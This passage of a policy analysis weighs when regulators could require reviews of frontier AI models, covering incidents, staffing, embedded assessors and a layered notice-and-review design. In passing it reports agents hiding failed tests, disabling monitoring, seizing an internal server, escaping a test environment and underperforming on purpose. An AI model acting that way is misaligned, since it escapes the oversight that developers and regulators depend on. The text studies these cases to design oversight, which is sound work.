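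A better rule would compare the current model with the last reviewed version on its score for each dangerous ability, its tools and permissions, its safeguards, and whether it works alone or with other agents. Only the scores need a numerical limit. For permissions and safeguards, the company can list in advance the changes that always require a review, such as letting the model start training runs.

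### Fixed dates

The EU code requires an updated Model Report at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market. A company can skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the model has not changed, or if the model is similarly safe to a reference model. California normally requires summaries of internal-use assessments every three months.

A fixed date triggers a review even if nobody has noticed a change or wants to admit one. The review can catch forgotten variants and permissions that have spread from one team to another. Regulators can also easily see when a report is late.

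The main weakness of fixed dates is that a lot can change between them. In the example, six months of weekly 3% gains would more than double the model's score. A developer could also create a new variant, use it heavily and retire it between two reports. Shorter intervals would catch more but would also produce many reviews of models that have barely changed. Fixed dates also do little to help reviewers if the developer only has to send a summary, because reviewers can't then compare the present version with the one they last examined.

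### Incidents

An incident can show that a review was wrong even if the model has not changed. Under the EU code, a company may have to update its Model Report after a serious incident or a near miss, which is a situation that could have become a serious incident but did not. The agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI server in early July 2026, days before the Hugging Face breach, was arguably a near miss. The code also counts incidents involving a similar model, so a failure at one company could require another to review its own model again.

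Reports to the authorities have deadlines, which depend on the harm:

| Rule | Event | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
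| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The EU deadlines run from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

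SB 53 requires a developer to report an incident but does not require it to reassess the model before using it again. The EU code links reporting and review more closely, but it requires an update only if the incident materially undermines the original justification. Incident triggers are useful for correcting a review, but they are a poor way to find out that one was needed, because they miss dangerous changes that have not yet caused visible trouble and incidents that a company's monitors fail to detect.

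### Two changes that a capability score would miss

Suppose a company has reviewed its public model and now wants ten engineers to use a helpful-only version. The new version may be no more capable than the public one, in which case a rule based on capability would not require another review. But if the original review relied on refusals to prevent misuse, its conclusion does not apply to the helpful-only version.

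The EU code deals with this fairly well because it generally treats versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model and says evaluators should have access to them. The Model Report must also describe the versions in use and how their risks differ. A proper first review would therefore have covered the helpful-only version. If it did not, the company could hardly call that version similarly safe, at least for misuse, because it lacks safeguards that the reviewed version had. The new review could be short and focus on who has access, how the company monitors them and how it protects the weights. SB 53, by contrast, would not require a new transparency report for the engineers' use.

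In the other case, the company leaves the model's weights alone but gives it tools to run commands on production servers. Tests of the model without those tools would give the same results as before. The EU code lists additional tools as an example of a material change, but it does not clearly require the company to finish a review before staff use them. In California, the developer could argue that it has modified the software around the model and not the model itself.

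In both cases, the best trigger for a new review is the change of setting that removes the safeguards or grants the permission. A review on a fixed date could come up to three months after the change on California's usual schedule, and a review triggered by an incident would come only after something had gone wrong.

### Emergency changes

Sometimes a company needs to change a model before anyone can review the change. Suppose monitors find that a widely used coding agent has started hiding failed tests, and engineers have trained a version that no longer seems to do this. If every change had to wait for a full review, staff would have to keep using the worse version or stop work.

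Some fixes only reduce what a model can do, such as removing a tool, blocking network access or adding a filter. A company should be free to make these immediately and report them afterwards. Retraining is less predictable, and the EU code mentions that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances harder to identify. An agent retrained to stop hiding failed tests might therefore still hide them in ways that are harder to detect. The retrained agent could go to a small group after quick tests, with a deadline for the full review.

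The EU code offers a partial template for this. A company acting in good faith can delay its full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The delay applies only to the report. A deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier justification still needs a full assessment before it reaches the market.

While a review is under way, the simplest option is usually to go back to the last reviewed version and its permissions, though this won't help if that version caused the incident that prompted the review. The company could keep using the changed model if the change is easy to reverse, monitoring still works and nobody widens the model's access in the meantime. It should stop using the model if the model has evaded its monitoring, or has acted outside its permissions and the company can't explain how.

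Stopping the use of a model can also be risky. Anthropic uses Mythos Preview for security and deployment safeguards, so switching it off without a replacement could weaken the company's defences. Reviewers should therefore establish in advance what would replace the model if staff had to stop using it.

If every incident report led to an automatic shutdown, staff would have a strong reason to classify serious incidents as minor. Existing rules reduce this incentive a little. Under the EU code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a company can file a first report before it knows the cause. California lets developers amend their reports and exempts the reports from its public records law. But neither promises immunity, and companies have probably noticed that California's lawsuit against OpenAI cites an incident count that came from OpenAI.

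A rule could be more effective if it based any shutdown on what the model did, not on whether the company reported it. Concealing an incident should carry a heavier penalty than reporting it late, and a prompt report should carry no penalty of its own. Companies should also be able to make safety fixes, such as removing a dangerous permission, without waiting for approval, but they should have to explain the changes afterwards.

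## Which combination of triggers could be administered?

No single trigger covers every way a model can do harm before it is released, or even if it is never released. An authority would have to combine several triggers and keep the number of reviews within what its staff can handle. It would also have to find out about models that developers would rather not disclose.

### Five cases and five triggers

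The cases below are invented but stay close to the events of 2026. The model with six weeks of internal use resembles Mythos Preview, except that it then goes to the general public. The research model runs experiments and writes code for staff, and the company never plans to release it. The helpful-only variant and the model with new tools come from models that have already passed a review. The checkpoint escapes its test environment while evaluators have its safeguards switched off.

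| Case | Release | Training compute | Capability test | Scope of internal use | Material change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model released after six weeks of internal use | Yes, six weeks late | Yes, during training | Yes, if a test is due before use | Yes, before extensive use | Later versions only |
| Research model, never released | No | Yes, during training | Yes, if someone has to test it | Yes, before staff rely on it | Later versions only |
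| Helpful-only variant | No | No, because fine-tuning adds too little | No, because the score barely changes | Yes, before practical use | Yes, before the safeguards come off |
| Checkpoint that causes harm in a test | No | Yes, beforehand, but along with every other large model | Only if an earlier checkpoint scored high | No, because testing is exempt | Usually only after the harm |
| Reviewed model given new tools | No | No | No, if the test leaves out the tools | Yes, before the permission changes | Yes, before the permission changes |
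| Whose information? | Anyone's, since a launch is public | The developer's training records, or its cloud provider's | The developer's results, or an outside tester's | The developer's access settings and usage logs | The developer's settings and version history |

A release trigger leads to a review in only one of the five cases, and that review comes six weeks late. A scope trigger leads to a review in four, the most of any trigger, but it misses the checkpoint case because any workable rule exempts testing. A compute trigger would prompt a review before the harm in that case, but it would also flag every other large model in training. The checkpoint case requires a review of how the test is contained and supervised. A developer knows when it is about to run a hacking test without safeguards, so that step can also trigger a review.

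Capability tests add little to the coverage in the table. They are more useful for deciding which of the many models above a compute limit deserve a full review.

### How many reviews?

Suppose an authority oversees five developers that each release six models a year. Reviewing every release would mean 30 reviews a year. Requiring a quarterly report from each developer would mean 20 reports. Reviewing one checkpoint from each developer every week would mean 260 reviews, even if no developer had more than one model in training at a time.

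We can convert these counts into staff numbers by assuming that a full review takes four people four weeks, or 80 person-days. Checking a quarterly report takes 10 person-days, checking an automatic test result takes half a person-day, and a reviewer works 220 days a year. All of these figures are invented.

| Scheme | Items a year | Days of work | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of every release | 30 | 2,400 | 11 |
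| Quarterly reports | 20 | 200 | 1 |
| Full review of every weekly checkpoint | 260 | 20,800 | 95 |
| Automatic tests of weekly checkpoints, full review of those flagged | 260 tests, 13 reviews | 1,170 | 5 |

The 13 reviews in the last row are based on a further assumption, that 10 of the 260 checkpoints are dangerous. A test that flags 80% of the dangerous checkpoints and 2% of the 250 harmless ones picks out 8 + 5 = 13 and misses two dangerous ones. With a lower alert level, the test might flag nine of the ten dangerous checkpoints, but also 10% of the harmless ones. That would require 34 full reviews and 13 reviewers, or 21 more reviews to find one more dangerous checkpoint.

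Failing to flag one checkpoint may not matter much if the next one triggers an alert a week later. Testing the next checkpoint doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose, because it would probably do so again.

An authority could also save work by inspecting different things at different intervals. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, the technical systems around them and company governance. Model audits cost the most, go out of date fastest and cause the most friction. Logging, access controls and monitoring change more slowly, and one inspection of them is relevant to every model the company runs. The authority could therefore automate most model tests and have its staff inspect these systems.

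### Finding models that nobody has announced

An authority cannot request the records of a model it does not know exists. This is the hardest form of the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe.

Events in 2026 suggest that developers will not always volunteer the information. Reuters notes that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's Attorney General opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena later that month. His office says the company has still not answered its detailed questions about the roughly 80 incidents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office. No court has tested either account.

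Six tools could help, and each leaves a gap that another can partly fill:

| Tool | What the authority learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Which companies to watch | Nothing about the models inside them |
| Notice of internal deployment | That a model exists, and what it may do | The developer decides whether to send it |
| Retained logs | What a model did, months later if necessary | Useful only to someone who knows what to ask for |
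| Outside audit | Whether notices and logs match practice | Limited by the auditor's access, time and independence |
| Whistleblowing | What managers have left out | Unpredictable, and risky for the employee |
| Penalties | Nothing directly, but concealment becomes more expensive | Weak if discovery is unlikely |

An auditor can look for models that a developer has not reported by checking how much computing power the company used. The developer's job schedulers and cloud bills record this, whatever it calls its models. If the reported models account for 92% of internal run-time compute, for example, the auditor can ask what used the other 8%. This check would miss a small model with dangerous permissions, so the auditor should also list every account that can change training code or start a training run.

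OpenAI has disclosed that agents in internal use were able to disable monitoring, so a developer should store logs about its models where no agent can alter them.

Employees may know about a model that isn't in any notice, but they need to be confident that they can report it. OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. As thezvi understands it, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other staff may now be more cautious about talking to outsiders. A legal channel for reporting to the authority would protect them better than a company's promise.

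The right size for a penalty depends on the chance of discovery. If hiding a model saves a company $50 million and the authority finds one hidden model in ten, the penalty must exceed $500 million to make hiding it unprofitable on average. If audits raise the chance of discovery to one in two, the penalty need only exceed $100 million.

### Drug trials and nuclear inspectors

Officials in some other fields get information well before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper give two American examples. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear facilities with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies send the FDA detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

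The drug comparison suits a model's first practical use but works less well afterwards. The compound stays the same throughout a drug trial, while a model in internal use may change every week. Drug trials also take years, and an AI company would replace its model several times in that period.

Nuclear inspection is a closer comparison for reviewing internal use because it monitors a continuous operation. But a reactor stays in one place, while a developer can copy a model to another data centre in hours. Nuclear inspectors also know from long experience which readings indicate trouble, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is working against its developer. An inspector with live access to the logs of 30,000 agents would need methods that researchers are still developing.

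### OpenAI's embedded assessors

The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 is the nearest thing AI has to resident inspectors. All four organisations in it are private, and OpenAI agreed separate terms with each. Anthropic had announced its own arrangement with METR a month earlier.

| Assessor and company | What it examines | Time and access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with redactions of confidential material |
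| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | After OpenAI redacts confidential material |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site; selected models and test results | No public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | "Deep access", not further defined | Some findings, but mainly written for OpenAI's researchers |
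| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto; METR may dispute redactions in public |

Evaluators have better publication rights than they used to. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. Under the new terms, which thezvi quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the deal. Transluce has less freedom to publish on the points that matter most for unreleased models. It hopes for a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models.

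METR will set its own priorities, but only within the one training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR had asked for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions. The magazine, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, adds that in many cases the company approves each member of an assessment team and chooses which staff they may interview. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

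The pilots fall short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman promised in September. Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Korbak knows the arrangements well because he was OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, but he has a grievance. OpenAI's head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, replied that assessors get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

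A regulator should worry more about who selects the models. Apollo and Transluce see the models OpenAI selects, so they are unlikely to discover one it has not mentioned. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments either. It therefore remains unclear whether the company reviews each model before letting it out of isolation.

### Anthropic's programme and the White House Accord

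METR has a better chance of finding an unannounced model at Anthropic. Its staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The access and its terms are new. Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

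Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will get less access. Those in the lowest of the company's three tiers do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Only METR is in the top tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but Anthropic still chooses them.

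These reviews can also come too late to affect internal use. METR published its reviews of two sections of the August risk report on 20 October and 5 November, at least seven weeks after the report. Staff were already using Model 2 heavily when the report came out.

ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its assessments to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Crowell & Moring's summary describes four layers in the one-page Accord: controls that monitor models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The committee must also make sure the company fixes the problems found.

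The Accord is broader than OpenAI's pilots in one respect, because the outside evaluator is supposed to establish whether the company's controls work as intended. METR had already published the results of a similar small-scale exercise in October. Over three weeks, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities.

But the Accord contains no trigger, because it doesn't require an audit to be finished before any particular event. A company could comply by having a yearly audit that never covered its newest model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the Accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. The minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 could fill some of these gaps. Until then, the main legal risk for a company that breaks its commitments is probably a claim that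 it misled the public, like the one California has brought against OpenAI.

### A layered design

The triggers that work best in the five cases can be arranged so that cheap steps come first and only a few models go on to the expensive ones. The design below assumes a public authority that picks the outside assessors and charges developers for the assessors' work. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead testing, and CAISI's evaluations of unreleased models suggest that officials could lead it.

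A developer first gives notice by registering when it plans a training run above the compute limit. It lists each model and its variants, including helpful-only ones. It updates the entry before staff first use a model for practical work and before any test of dangerous abilities with the safeguards off. For these tests, it describes the containment and names the person who can stop them. The developer does not have to wait for approval after giving notice, so a small group can start work the same day with limited tools.

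The developer also runs automatic tests on a checkpoint every week and on each model before its first practical use. It tests them with their refusals removed and with access to the tools that staff will have. The authority audits a sample of the results. A full review follows if a model reaches the alert level or if the developer cannot rule out a dangerous capability.

A full review is also due before extensive use. Under the draft definition, use is extensive if the model has unsupervised power over code and training, safeguards are missing, the model does a large volume of work, or people rely on its output without checking it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a useful format, in which the developer states its safety claims and evaluators try to verify or falsify them. The review lasts four weeks. If the authority has raised no reasoned objection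 by then, the company may go ahead. At release, reviewers only need to compare the product with the version they examined.

To keep the findings current, developers report every quarter. A short review is also due before they remove safeguards or grant one of the listed permissions, and after a serious incident or near miss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a precedent for the quarterly reporting. METR assessed companies instead of individual models, had access to their most capable internal models, and designed the exercise to be repeated on a schedule, regardless of model releases.

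If the first case followed Mythos Preview's dates, the developer would send notice by 24 February and the review would end on 24 March, two weeks before the announcement. The research model would go through the same notice and review, even with no release plan. The helpful-only variant and the model with new tools would each need a short review before an engineer changed the setting. For the checkpoint, an assessor could question the containment before the test began. This last result is the least certain of the five, since OpenAI's own responders looked at the Hugging Face evaluation beforehand and let it continue.

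### Costs, delays and objections

With the same invented figures, the design needs 13 reviewers, compared with 11 for a full review of every release. If the tests flag 13 checkpoints a year and each developer puts two new models into extensive use, there would be 23 full reviews, taking 1,840 days. The other work would take 1,030 days: 130 for the automatic tests, 200 for quarterly reports, 400 for 40 short reviews, and 300 for comparing 30 releases with versions already reviewed. The total is 2,870 days. Developers would also have to provide staff time, computing power and secure offices.

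Delay would be a larger burden for companies. If the length of task that models can complete (their time horizon) doubles every four months, a company that always waits four weeks for review will be using models with a time horizon about 15% shorter than an equally good rival that never waits. That delay is tolerable if every serious competitor follows the same rule, but it is a real handicap if some are in countries without one. Allowing limited use during the review would reduce the disadvantage.

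Confidentiality is a harder problem. A register of every company's strongest unreleased models, with their permissions and weaknesses, would attract hostile intelligence services. The authority can reduce the danger by leaving the weights with the developer and running tests on the developer's machines. Gomez and colleagues suggest tiered access, clean rooms and limits on how long and how fast an auditor can extract information. They also accept that the most informative technical material for an audit is the most sensitive.

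Six people, or 13, may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners. The arithmetic partly supports him. If six assessors each read 50 transcripts a day, they would cover 1,500 a week, or 1.5% of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag. If chosen at random, those 1,500 would reveal any problem that affects one transcript in a hundred. But if only five of the 100,000 were serious, the assessors would have about a 7% chance of seeing even one.

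Using AI is not yet a good way to read the rest. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than human researchers'. An authority with limited staff would do better to test whether the company's monitors work than to look for incidents itself.

Opponents of prior approval would object to the whole design. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licence, and President Trump described the Accord as corporate "self-policing". Their most persuasive argument is that officials who can delay a model could use that power to punish a company or favour its rival. The confusion over GPT-5.6 in June also showed how little a developer may know about what it has to do. A fixed deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would limit officials' discretion, though a determined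 administration could still find grounds to object to a model. The tests are also uncertain enough that many such objections would rest on weak evidence.

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that wide access to AI is a form of safety. According to the L.A. Times, they wrote that a future with broadly distributed power is safer because more people can help society adapt. This is a serious objection to delaying releases, but not to reviewing internal use, where the developer has capabilities that nobody else can study or prepare for. A rule that delayed only releases would prolong the developer's exclusive access to those capabilities.

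People who want stricter rules will object to the four-week deadline, because an overstretched authority could approve dangerous models by doing nothing. The default could be reversed for a small class of models. If a developer cannot rule out a capability at its highest threshold, as OpenAI could not with Astra in August 2026, extensive use would need the authority's explicit consent. This is prior approval, and its opponents would resist it, but it would apply to very few models a year. OpenAI had placed only Astra at that level by September.
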